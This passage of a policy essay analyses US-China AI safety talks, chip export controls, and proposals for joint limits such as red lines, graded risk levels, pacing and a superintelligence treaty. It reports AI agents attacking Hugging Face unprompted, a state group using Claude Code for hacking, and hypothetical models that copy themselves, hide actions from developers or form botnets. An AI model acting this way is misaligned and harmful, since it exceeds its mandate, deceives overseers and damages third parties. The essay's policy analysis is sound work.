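They offer two precedents. Boeing and Airbus compete for customers while following shared safety standards, which shows that rivals can have common rules. But aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft, and neither company is an arm of a hostile state. The second precedent is closer to the AI case. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of newborn twins. After an international outcry, China punished him and tightened its rules on gene editing, which now largely match Western ones, at least on paper. Beijing can evidently raise a safety standard without getting chips or tariff cuts in return, but it gave up little in this case because editing embryos was never central to its rivalry with the United States.

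Washington's plan is now close to these versions. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two countries to use the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He added that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

### Starting with a narrow definition

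The Center for American Progress report answers Yuyuantantian directly. Its writers say that the distinction between genuine threats and mere competition would have to be the starting point for any serious discussion. They proposed five results for the September talks:

1. An "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns.
2. A definition of the "genuine security threat" from frontier AI that would require steps to pace development.
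3. A working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting.
4. A joint declaration that both countries should publish their research on alignment (getting models to do what people intend) and control.
5. A joint statement by Trump and Xi on the risk of losing control of AI.

The definition would start narrow and could expand later. Under the proposal, the Americans would also open with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face attack and take questions from the Chinese side, so that both delegations could discuss a real case before arguing about wording.

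The report uses Yuyuantantian's phrase for a different purpose. If both governments agreed that a model is a genuine threat when it can escape from its developer's computers and resist being shut down, then under the report's plan, a model approaching that point would be a reason for both to slow down. The agreement would not settle whether Washington may deny Chinese companies advanced chips, which was a large part of what Beijing wanted the line between threats and competition to settle. The report's plan therefore requires separate talks and only the half of separate classification that identifies threats. It does not call for separate measures. The report recommends that the delegations resist spending the meeting on distillation and export controls, which it treats as important but competitive matters.

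They also argue that Washington has mostly met Beijing's demand that American rules bind American companies first. The government took Anthropic's Fable and Mythos off the market for weeks, while its framework for reviewing new models exempts Chinese open-weight models. An Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028.

That is too generous to Washington. Beijing asked for published rules, but the administration has kept its framework secret, a secrecy the report criticizes. The order against Anthropic restricted foreign access to the company's models, so a Chinese official could easily see it as another measure against foreigners. But the report is right that American companies face real restrictions, which Yuyuantantian barely acknowledged.

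In September the two governments agreed on an incident channel and another meeting in November. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) does not list a definition among the results.

### Talking while the controls stay

Some of these writers defend export controls, but MacCarthy and Schonander say only that the safety talks should not decide the future of the controls. Their reason is practical. Many members of Congress want tougher controls and might still support cooperation on what the two writers call "common AI hygiene", but they would probably turn against the talks if the talks could weaken the controls. Others, including Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls in the Biden administration, want both talks and tighter controls. Another reason for separation is the 2024 meeting in Geneva, where the Americans came to discuss technical risks and the Chinese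 delegation wanted to discuss chips.

This separation can look one-sided to Beijing, because Washington asks Chinese experts to explain what they test for and what has gone wrong while denying Chinese laboratories the chips they need to catch up. Former American officials have recommended the talks as a way to learn about Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). That rationale is unlikely to reassure Chinese officials. According to Domino Theory, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, argues that cooperation may not survive "sharper competitive denial", especially if Americans publicly attribute China's progress to theft and loopholes.

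The complaint has some force, but if the safety talks cannot cover American chip controls, they cannot cover Chinese mineral controls either. China supplies minerals that chipmakers need, and in 2025 it issued what Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, calls extreme export controls on rare earths. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, defends competing and talking at once, and says that he worked hard in office to keep the American lead. The two sets of controls do not hurt AI developers equally, because chips matter more directly to a laboratory that wants to train a better model next month.

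In November both governments tried talking about AI while the chip restrictions continued. Three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. Yet at the meeting the two leaders pledged more cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese account in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. The new chip rules did not stop the two leaders from discussing AI that week, but one cordial summit is weak evidence that such talks can be kept apart from chip disputes.

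AI risk talks are also less separate in practice than the Brookings writers would like. In September the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said that chip controls were not part of the proposed AI discussions. But Bessent presented the AI proposal to Vice-Premier He during economic talks that also covered tariffs and critical minerals, according to Khaama Press' *US Proposes AI Security Hotline With China Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit*. Officials who handle all these subjects together can trade concessions on one for concessions on another, even if no such bargain is on the agenda.

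### What Beijing would get

The Brookings plan may offer Beijing too little, because it excludes both better chips and access to models such as Mythos, which China has asked for and which could matter a great deal to it. Excluding model access is especially hard to defend. Anthropic uses Mythos to help 150 organisations in 15 countries find and repair flaws in their software, but none of them is Chinese. Helping a Chinese hospital repair its systems would fit under cybersecurity, the first item on the Brookings list. MacCarthy and Schonander concede that access might be useful for defence, but leave it out because it is "politically radioactive" in Washington, in Triolo's words. There may also be good security reasons to refuse access, since Mythos can be used to attack, but the reason they give is American politics, which has nothing to do with the distinction between threats and competition.

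China could still gain a good deal. American laboratories are ahead, so some new dangers will probably appear there first, and an early warning would give Chinese companies and officials time to prepare. China also has less experience testing for catastrophic risks, as Knight and Singer point out, and would save time by learning how American experts design their tests. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua CISS sees another benefit, because governments may soon struggle to tell a malfunctioning AI system from a deliberate attack. Both countries would want a way to find out before they retaliated.

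Beijing has accepted a dialogue and an incident channel while Washington kept its chip controls, which suggests that these benefits matter to Beijing, although it has not yet had to give up much for them. McGuire thinks September's limited results may be close to the most that the relationship can support, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. If Beijing wanted only chips, Sheehan would have the United States walk away. Washington would lose the talks, but it would avoid trading chips for promises that he thinks would be nearly worthless.

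### Decisions outside the room

Narrow technical talks may also leave out the decisions that matter most. Experts could agree on an excellent test for hacking skills, and a company could still release a model that the test showed to be dangerous. The experts would have no say over the release, the pace of development or either military's use of AI.

The usual reply is that more ambitious talks would achieve less. According to China Daily, James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, told a Brookings audience in October that arms control was the wrong framework for now. He said the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data for such negotiations. Sullivan recalls that even the one-sentence statement on human control of nuclear weapons took more than a year to negotiate. Chinese officials are suspicious of American proposals to reduce risk, and Russia had opposed similar language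 elsewhere. A treaty on frontier models would presumably take much longer.

MacCarthy and Schonander hope that such statements can grow out of technical talks. They point out that neither government made its restraint on nuclear weapons conditional on the other's, and that the two negotiated only when and how to announce that restraint. Trump and Xi may have done something similar in November. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent said in an interview that they had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", and that Washington would keep restricting chip sales. In Xinhua's account, Xi spoke more generally about keeping AI under human control.

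This method works for restraints that each government would choose on its own, but it works badly for a slowdown, which neither may want unless the other slows down too. On 8 September Bessent told an audience that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause", and no exchange of testing methods would remove that obstacle. Sheehan admits that parallel action might prove insufficient and that the two governments would then have to adapt quickly. But a more ambitious agreement would take a long time to negotiate, so they may have to start on it before they know whether the modest approach has failed.

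### If the definition grows

A definition that starts narrow can grow in ways that one side did not expect. The Center for American Progress wants the definition to expand over time, which is sensible because models change quickly. But American officials might want to add distillation, and Chinese officials might want to add threats to ideological security. Cai Cuihong of Fudan warns against this kind of growth, saying that AI security should not become "an all-purpose justification" for restricting civilian technology, as AI Safety China reports.

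If every addition needs both governments' consent, neither can write its own wishes into the text. But either can still broadly interpret a phrase that both have already accepted, such as "loss of control." The report concedes that Chinese writers define this term in many ways. An American official could argue that any open-weight model is out of control once its developer has published it, and a Chinese official could say the same of a chatbot that keeps evading the censors.

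MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, suggests that a neutral technical body set standards for AI models covering cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of human control. Authorised auditors would test every model against these standards, including Chinese open-weight ones, and platforms such as Hugging Face would have to check that foreign open models had passed before hosting them. MacCarthy wants the models that pass to compete on their merits. He worries that Washington will otherwise shut out Chinese models to protect American companies, as it already protects carmakers with high tariffs on Chinese electric vehicles.

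This goes well beyond MacCarthy's Brookings proposal. It would require classifying the three kinds of danger separately, and it would introduce separate measures in the market for models, because models would be excluded for failing a safety test. Chip controls could stay as they are. MacCarthy's plan also has a weakness that Beijing would notice at once. He suggests that China might "piggy-back off the US system", but Yuyuantantian's writers object to American standards becoming everyone's default.

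Governments will also be less tempted to stretch a definition if the consequences are small. Under Knight and Singer's approach, adding a danger to the list would mean more testing, which is inconvenient for a company but rarely disastrous. Under the Center for American Progress plan, it could mean slowing down, so each government would have a strong reason to include dangers where its rival's models were ahead and leave out those where its own were.

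## The case that the lead in AI is itself a security matter

Many people in Washington would put a Chinese lead in AI at the top of any list of security threats. If they are right, nobody can fully separate security from technological competition, because every Chinese advance in chips or models makes the threat worse. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. AI will soon decide which countries have the most military and economic power.
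2. An authoritarian state that led in AI would use it to repress its own people and coerce other countries.
3. Therefore, staying ahead of China is security policy.

Because somebody will lead, supporters of this argument also have to believe that the United States would do less harm with the lead than China would.

### How its supporters make the argument

Anthropic made the argument in its May 2026 paper *2028*, which imagines two futures. The company expects "transformative AI" by 2028 and likens it to a country of geniuses in a data centre. In the good scenario, Washington has tightened its chip controls and disrupted distillation, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. An American laboratory makes an advance as large as Mythos in 2028, and China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. In the bad scenario, Chinese laboratories are only a few months behind, and Beijing compensates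 by deploying its models faster in the army and the economy and by selling cheap data centres abroad.

Anthropic uses Mythos to support the first premise. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Communist Party would have had the first chance to use it against American infrastructure. Anthropic supports the second premise with the example of Xinjiang, where security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric data and communications surveillance. Repression still requires many human enforcers, and powerful AI could do much of their work.

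Anthropic thinks the United States can keep its lead because China is short of compute. It cites a forecast that Huawei will produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027. It also cites an estimate that tighter restrictions would leave the United States with about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. Such figures vary a lot, partly because some count the chips China makes and others count the chips its companies use.

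Chhabra (2025) argues in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, his December testimony to a Senate subcommittee, that matching China in AI would not be enough and that the American lead should be as large as possible. China added more than ten times as much electricity-generating capacity as the United States in 2024 and has over 200 times its shipbuilding capacity, so with equally good models it might produce more weapons and goods. Chhabra told the senators that advanced chips and the tools to make them were the most important factor Washington could control.

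The Trump administration is blunter. "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this," Bessent said on 8 September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. When a reporter asked Trump five days later whether the industry should slow down, he replied that America was ahead and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). Both men also had a domestic reason to make the stakes sound high, because many voters were trying to keep new data centres out of their towns.

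These statements mix a narrow claim with a broad one. The narrow claim is that the Chinese state should not be the first to have an AI that can shut down a power grid. That could justify limits on the compute and models China would need to build one. The broad claim is that market share is a security matter too. Anthropic counts domestic adoption and global distribution among the fronts of the competition, and Chhabra worries about whose AI infrastructure the rest of the world will use. On this view, American security suffers when a Kenyan hospital picks a cheap Chinese model.

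Beijing's complaint that national security is being overstretched is much stronger against the broad claim. Anthropic could answer that today's sales pay for tomorrow's frontier model, which is true. But nearly everything a Chinese AI company sells helps pay for its next model, so this reasoning would make nearly all of its business a security matter.

### Whether a lead buys safety

Anthropic adds that a lead makes AI safer. When Chinese models are close behind, American companies feel pressure to release products early and skip precautions, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. A country with a one-year lead can use a few months of it for testing.

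Anthropic's Mythos model offers some support for treating the lead as a security matter. Anthropic gave it first to selected partners, and the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month with its help than in all of 2025. If a Chinese company had published an equally capable open-weight model that same week, attackers would have had that model too, and the head start would have helped defenders much less.

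The US government has mostly treated its lead as a reason to keep going. In September, Trump used it to explain why he did not want to slow down. He then told the United Nations that his administration rejected "any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI, according to The Conversation's *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026). Bessent had already ruled out a pause because China would not pause either. If the administration will not slow down while it is ahead, because it wants to stay ahead, and could not slow down if it were level, then it will not slow down whatever the size of its lead. But Bessent has also said that the United States could hold safety talks "because we are in the lead" (quoted by the Institute for Peace & Diplomacy, 2026).

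A national lead also gives individual companies little room to slow down. If Anthropic were a year ahead of every Chinese laboratory but only a week ahead of OpenAI, it would still be under pressure to release its next model. Anthropic's paper does not specify how much of the 12-to-24-month lead America should spend on safety, though Amodei's later call for pacing suggests that he would spend some of it.

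The leader might be able to slow down without losing much ground. Matt Sheehan compares the United States to a speedboat and China to the water skier behind it, because Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models and would have to slow down when the Americans did. The Conversation uses the comparison to argue that American regulation would hold back China as well. The argument applies only to the part of China's progress that comes from American models, and it is hard to say how large that part is. But to the extent that Sheehan is right, an American pause would partly slow China whether it wanted to slow down or not, which weakens Bessent's objection.

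### How careful Chinese developers are

Anthropic's claim would be stronger if Chinese developers took less care than American ones. Anthropic reports that, as of 2025, only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results, and none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. These numbers match a survey covering May 2024 to June 2025 by Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy in Beijing. Nine of the 13 had published technical reports, according to ZDNet Korea's *말로만 끝내지 않는 中…AI 안전 논문 폭증에 연구그룹 '3배' 늘었다*, so most of those reports left out safety test results.

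The column that Jewish World Review reposted gives the newer count of five developers out of ten. The earlier count was three out of 13, but the two proportions aren't directly comparable because the samples differ. If the newer sample only dropped three companies that had published nothing, the count for the same ten companies rose from three to five.

Concordia AI's own monitoring in 2026 covers yet another group of models, from 15 developers around the world, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, according to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*. In May Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. By August its risk indices had risen severalfold, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. Because these trends combine American and Chinese developers, they do not show which country's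 models are safer.

The research firm SemiAnalysis reports a much harsher figure for China. It found specific safety results for 31 of the 857 models that nine Chinese companies had released since 2021, or 3.6 per cent, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. Only nine models had results by the day of release. The method gives a minor version as much weight as a company's best model, and SemiAnalysis offered no American figures for comparison. But that weighting does not explain its further finding that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks together.

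Developers may run safety tests that they never publish. CAICT, a research institute under China's industry ministry, has found high risks in Chinese models but keeps most of the results anonymous, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. One round in July 2025 covered 15 models from three companies. Chinese safety work is also short of money. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* estimates that Western philanthropists give $250 million to $600 million a year for AI safety, while independent Chinese groups have almost nothing. Research is still growing, and Concordia AI counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier safety in April 2026, up from around 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026).

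Anthropic is probably right that the best American companies disclose more. But the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, gave failing grades in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) to one company each from the United States (xAI), China (DeepSeek) and Europe (Mistral). It gave Anthropic the highest grade. An American lead therefore looks fairly reassuring if Anthropic holds it, but much less so if xAI does.

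### The security dilemma

A state that builds missiles to deter an attack cannot prove that it will never use them to start one. Its neighbour builds missiles in response, and the first state ends up no safer, although neither wanted a war. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma, in which each side's defensive step looks like a threat to the other.

The dilemma is worst when outsiders cannot tell defence from attack, as with Mythos, which is useful for both. Anthropic's paper quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had mounted a Gatling gun. Anthropic treats the remark as evidence that America should act now to extend its lead, but an official in Beijing could just as easily treat it as a reason to spend more on AI and test it less.

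Two countries can both have enough missiles to deter an attack, but they cannot both be ahead in AI. If Americans are safe only when China is two years behind, then by the same reasoning the Chinese are unsafe as long as they are behind. Zilan Qian could not find anybody in Washington who could say how large a lead would be enough, which makes the problem worse because Beijing cannot assume that the Americans will ever be satisfied.

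Pursuing a lead may even weaken the Chinese safety work that Anthropic wants to see. The Trump administration's 2025 AI plan opens by describing a race for "global dominance". At a meeting in Shanghai that summer, a Chinese participant complained that this made life very hard for people in China arguing for guardrails. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America, who attended, described the exchange to Transformer for its article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

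A defender of the lead can reply that the security dilemma applies to states that mainly want to be safe. Chhabra says the Chinese Communist Party instead wants "run-the-table dominance" of critical technologies. If he is right, American restraint would help Beijing without reassuring it. He cites an April 2025 speech in which Xi told the leadership to "face up to the gap" in AI and seize the initiative. But Xi might well have said the same thing if he only wanted China to stop depending on a hostile supplier.

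Transformer points out that China's main AI strategy, AI+, is about spreading applications through the economy and does not mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Beijing also has not pooled the country's compute, which a serious state project to build AGI would require. This is good evidence that China is not racing to build superintelligence, but weaker evidence that it does not aim to lead in AI, since Beijing announced in 2017 that it meant to be a world leader in the field by 2030.

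### Ding's objections

In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, identifies seven unsupported assumptions in Anthropic's paper. The most important ones concern the paper's first premise, that AI will soon determine who has power.

Ding notes that in January 2025 Amodei expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, and that by May 2026 the date had moved to 2028. Ding jokes that it is always two years away, but progress since then has been fast enough to make 2028 a reasonable guess. One reader commented on the essay that Ding hardly considers the possibility of AI improving itself, which could make transformative AI arrive much sooner.

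His point about what happens afterwards is better. Electricity took decades to change armies, mostly through communications, transport and logistics rather than new weapons. Anthropic, by contrast, expects a state to field a new AI capability "in weeks, not years". If AI spreads more like electricity, a lead of a few months in models matters much less than the ability to put them to use. Ding thinks China is poor at this; Chinese businesses, for example, use cloud computing at half the American rate. China's difficulty in putting technology to use also weakens Chhabra's case that a tie would favour China.

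Hacking is the obvious exception, because a hacker does not have to rebuild a factory or retrain an army. Chhabra testified that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations in 2025, and that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work itself. The group took up a new ability very quickly, and it did so with an American model, so America's lead did not protect the targets.

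Ding partly accepts another assumption, that the Chinese Communist Party would get first use of a Chinese equivalent of Mythos. China's rules on software vulnerabilities may require laboratories to report what they find to the government, although the rules are vague about who must report what. A recent case makes Anthropic's fear more plausible. Colville reports in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that Z.ai published a list of flaws GLM-5.3 had found, then took it down and announced that future findings would appear through state databases.

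Ding questions Anthropic's claim that a large lead is safer, citing in ChinAI a mathematical model by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues in which teams race to build AI and can go faster by skimping on safety. When each team knows only its own ability, adding more teams raises the danger in some conditions and lowers it in others. This result concerns how many teams are racing, not how far ahead the leader is, so it does little to weaken Anthropic's claim. Ding is more persuasive when he says that tighter chip controls will make Beijing less willing to cooperate on safety. He allows that the controls might still be justified, but he wants Anthropic to acknowledge this drawback.

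### Who gains from the race

For years, technology companies have used the Chinese threat to sell things. In 2017, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official concluded that it was a sales pitch, according to Transformer. In 2024, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz was paying for the website of opponents of a California bill on safety testing, who warned that the bill would let China take the lead.

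Companies also use the race to support whatever policy they already wanted. Anthropic says America will win by keeping advanced chips from China, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, says America will win by selling its technology to the world, so at least one of them must be wrong. Transformer discloses a possible conflict of interest of its own. Its main funder, Coefficient Giving, has close links with Anthropic and also paid for research institutes that influenced Biden's chip policy. Those ties would, if anything, have made Transformer gentler on Anthropic.

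Anthropic has a lot of money at stake. Investors valued it at $183 billion in September 2025, and its planned share sale could value it at several times that. Chip controls hold back competitors that sell similar models for much less. Action against distillation protects its product, and the government campaign it wants for American AI exports would bring it customers.

Anthropic's treatment of Chinese-owned companies shows how principle and interest can coincide. In 2025 it gave up customers by ending sales to these companies anywhere in the world, which Chhabra describes as putting national security ahead of near-term profit. He then asked Congress and the administration to consider similar limits for the whole sector, which would stop OpenAI and Google from taking on those customers.

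The argument may still be true, but this is a good reason to give more weight to people who reach the same conclusion and have no AI model to sell.

### Tighter controls and talks at the same time

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks that the lead is a security matter and that the two countries should talk about AI safety anyway. He worked on controls in government and is hardly neutral about them. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he accepts that both countries would suffer if terrorists used a model to make a biological weapon, and that preventing this will eventually take cooperation. But he believes that Beijing worries far more about falling behind, and that it will not accept limits that would keep it from catching up while it is only eight months behind and thinks it can close the gap.

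McGuire sees three ways to change Beijing's mind. Washington could let China catch up and hope for good behaviour. It could wait for an AI disaster as frightening as the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, after which the United States and the Soviet Union took only nine months to agree on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests. Or it could close every loophole in its export controls and extend the American lead to 18 or 24 months. He favours the third, arguing that a China that saw American AI as "a profound risk to its national security" would have a reason to negotiate limits on AI.

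Under McGuire's approach, the talks would cover only safety, and the Americans would refuse to discuss export controls. He therefore separates safety from competition in the talks but not in the measures he supports, since he wants the controls in order to keep the United States ahead. Even the separation in the talks is limited, because he expects pressure from the chip controls to make the talks succeed.

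McGuire's plan deliberately uses the security dilemma, because it depends on frightening Beijing. But fear might instead make Beijing try harder to catch up. The Soviet Union signed the agreements of 1963 but spent the following years building up its missile force, and the superpowers first agreed to limit their missiles in 1972, when the Soviets had roughly caught up. McGuire could reply that China cannot catch up without American technology. That may be true, but then his plan depends on how well the controls on that technology work.

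He also says nobody could verify an agreement today, yet he expects China would comply later because superior American AI might detect cheating. He does not explain how a better model would reveal what is happening inside a Chinese data centre.

Bessent's position is close to McGuire's. In early October, less than a month after his remark about there being no day after tomorrow, he called closer cooperation with China desirable and criticised "alarmism" about AI, according to International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026). But Washington might never complete McGuire's plan. An agreement would have to place at least modest limits on American models too, and a government two years ahead would have little reason to accept them. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that Trump, with a much smaller lead, wrote before the September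 summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". After the summit, he said he still intended to outpace China.

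## Proposals for joint limits on AI development and how they could be checked

McGuire wants his plan to end with limits on both countries' models, though he believes nobody could verify such limits today. Others have already proposed what the limits might be. A negotiator comparing these proposals would need to know what each one limits, what triggers the limit, who checks compliance, and what happens after a breach. Most are much clearer about what they forbid than about the consequences for a country that breaks the rules.

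### The scientists' red lines

In March 2024 Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) and agreed on red lines for AI systems. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* presents them as a way for countries to coordinate, and the signatories meant to add to the list later. No AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance;
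- unduly increase its own power and influence;
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction, or to violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons;
- carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
- mislead its creators about how likely it is to cross one of the other lines.

The wording of the first line comes from DailyAI's *Western, Chinese scientists draw AI development ‘red lines’* (2024), and the wording of the others comes from Silicon UK. Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher who attended, told Silicon UK that there was "remarkable agreement". *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* reports that the scientists presented the list to senior Chinese officials the next day and that the officials were enthusiastic.

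The lines have become harder to apply since then. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anybody asking them to, which looks like a clear breach of the line on cyberattacks. But the economic damage was minimal, so OpenAI could argue that its agents didn't cause the "serious" losses that the line requires. The line on self-improvement is also hard to apply, because Claude now writes more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic adds to its own systems. It is unclear whether an engineer who glances at a change and clicks "approve" has provided the human approval and assistance that the line requires. The scientists could reasonably leave this open in 2024, but an inspector would have to decide.

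IDAIS's later *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* calls for developers to demonstrate to their own country's authorities that their systems will not cross the red lines. An international body would set standards for verifying that each country enforces this, and countries could deny market access to those that do not comply. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, which knows the model best. The penalty would be weak between the United States and China, however. Anthropic already refuses to sell to Chinese-controlled companies, so losing the Chinese market would cost it very little. Losing the Indian or European market would cost it more, if those governments joined in.

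### Graded levels instead of a fixed line

In September 2026, Liu Chong proposed graded levels of risk and response instead of a fixed red line. Liu works at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank under the Ministry of State Security, and so is closer to the Chinese security services than most academics who make such proposals.

A hypothetical scale might have four levels. A model that sometimes ignores instructions might need extra tests, while one that hides its actions from its developer might have to stay off the internet. A model that copied itself to outside computers would be at the top level. Its developer would shut it down, and the two governments would notify each other. A single red line would require no action until a model had copied itself.

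Graded levels suit a poorly understood danger because governments can respond to early signs without agreeing that a catastrophe is near. They would also help with Xue Lan's worry that companies may not know beforehand when a model will cross a limit. However, four levels have three boundaries that governments could dispute, while any change to a single fixed limit would be obvious.

### Amodei's plan for pacing

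On 28 July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter, but the Center for American Progress points out that it does not define how pacing would work.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published that September, proposes a plan for slowing AI development and gives two reasons for it. The first is that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second is Amodei's fear that within six to 12 months, a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers). He would let training continue,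 but he wants companies to take enough time to make each model safe and outsiders to confirm that they have. He thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger, because today's models, unlike those of 2023, are capable enough for researchers to learn from them what can go wrong.

The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes a plan that starts inside AI laboratories. Third-party evaluators would have desks, access badges and company laptops, and would examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished product. Anthropic immediately committed to this step. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments where the law prevents this. Finally, the United States would try to coordinate with China.

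The limits would depend on what a model can do. Poe Zhao, founder of the publication Hello China Tech, told The Indian Express that checkpoints would take effect when a model showed specified dangerous capabilities. For example, a model that could break into a well-defended network might need stronger protection against theft before its developer trained it further.

Amodei describes four levels of agreement with China. The lowest is a ban on AI assistance with biological weapons, followed by required tests of powerful models before release, a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, and a full pause, which he considers unlikely because it would be so hard to verify. He expects a wider American lead over the next three to five years to create more room for negotiating limits, but the swarm he fears could arrive within one year. Only the lower-level agreements seem likely to be ready by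 then.

Amodei made the speed limit more concrete in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which sets out principles for American legislation, including limits on recursive self-improvement. Anthropic now waits 14 days before it lets a new frontier model help with research on future models, apart from safety work. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. An evaluator inside the company could check compliance fairly easily by comparing the date when training ended with the date when the model first worked on its successor.

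In *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express, Aditya Sinha argues that a speed limit needs "a speedometer nobody has built". Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, doubted on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that anybody can even measure where the frontier is. A fixed waiting period between new models would partly answer Sinha's complaint, because it doesn't require measuring speed or the frontier. But a company could still make each new model a much bigger step than the last, so the wait would slow development without setting a maximum speed.

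Sinha also doubts the independence of the evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sit inside banks, but those supervisors work for the government, whereas AI companies invite their evaluators in and keep a narrow power to redact what they report. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of six companies, none of them Chinese, signed on 29 September, has the same weakness. It calls for an independent outside auditor at each company but adds no legal requirement, and Trump described it as morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

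### A treaty against superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly all economically useful thinking. The statement is short and does not include inspectors or penalties.

A treaty draft published a month later, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), is much more detailed. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limited the scale of training and stopped dangerous research. Inspectors would track AI chips and verify what their owners used them for. The limit on training is set in compute, so it would apply before anyone knows what the finished model can do. This is crude, because it would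 stop some harmless large models and miss some dangerous small ones, but developers could not get around it by training a model to do badly on tests.

The proposal acknowledges that the world would give up some benefits of AI, industry and financial markets would suffer, verification might leak sensitive information, and the United States would lose its lead. It argues that these drawbacks are worth accepting because racing toward superintelligence is more dangerous. Anthropic and McGuire would find the loss of the US lead very hard to accept.

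### The proposals compared

| Proposal | What it limits | What triggers the limit | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS red lines | Self-copying, power-seeking, help with weapons, cyberattacks, deception | A system that has or shows the forbidden capability or behaviour | National authorities, using shared international standards | Possible loss of market access |
| Liu Chong's graded levels | Whatever the response at each level restricts | A rise in the level of risk | Somebody both sides trust to grade the risk | A stronger response at the next level |
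| Amodei's pacing plan | The rate at which companies improve frontier models | Specified dangerous capabilities, or a new model that could help build the next | Evaluators inside laboratories; for China, a method still to be found | Evaluators report it; under a law, an agency could extend the wait |
| Treaty against superintelligence | Large training runs and dangerous research | The scale of training, or the type of research | Inspectors who track chips and check their use | In the last resort, the other country resumes its own development |

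Enforcement is the weakest part of every proposal. No court can force the United States or China to shut down a data centre, so the main penalty for breaking a limit is that the other country stops observing it too, and this works only if that country discovers the violation in time.

The proposals also differ in how far the two governments must agree on what counts as a security threat. The IDAIS list and Liu's levels require both governments to accept the same description of a danger. A treaty based on compute can avoid some of that argument, but it restricts ordinary commercial models along with dangerous ones, and Beijing might well call this overstretching the concept of national security.

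### Why Washington will not slow down

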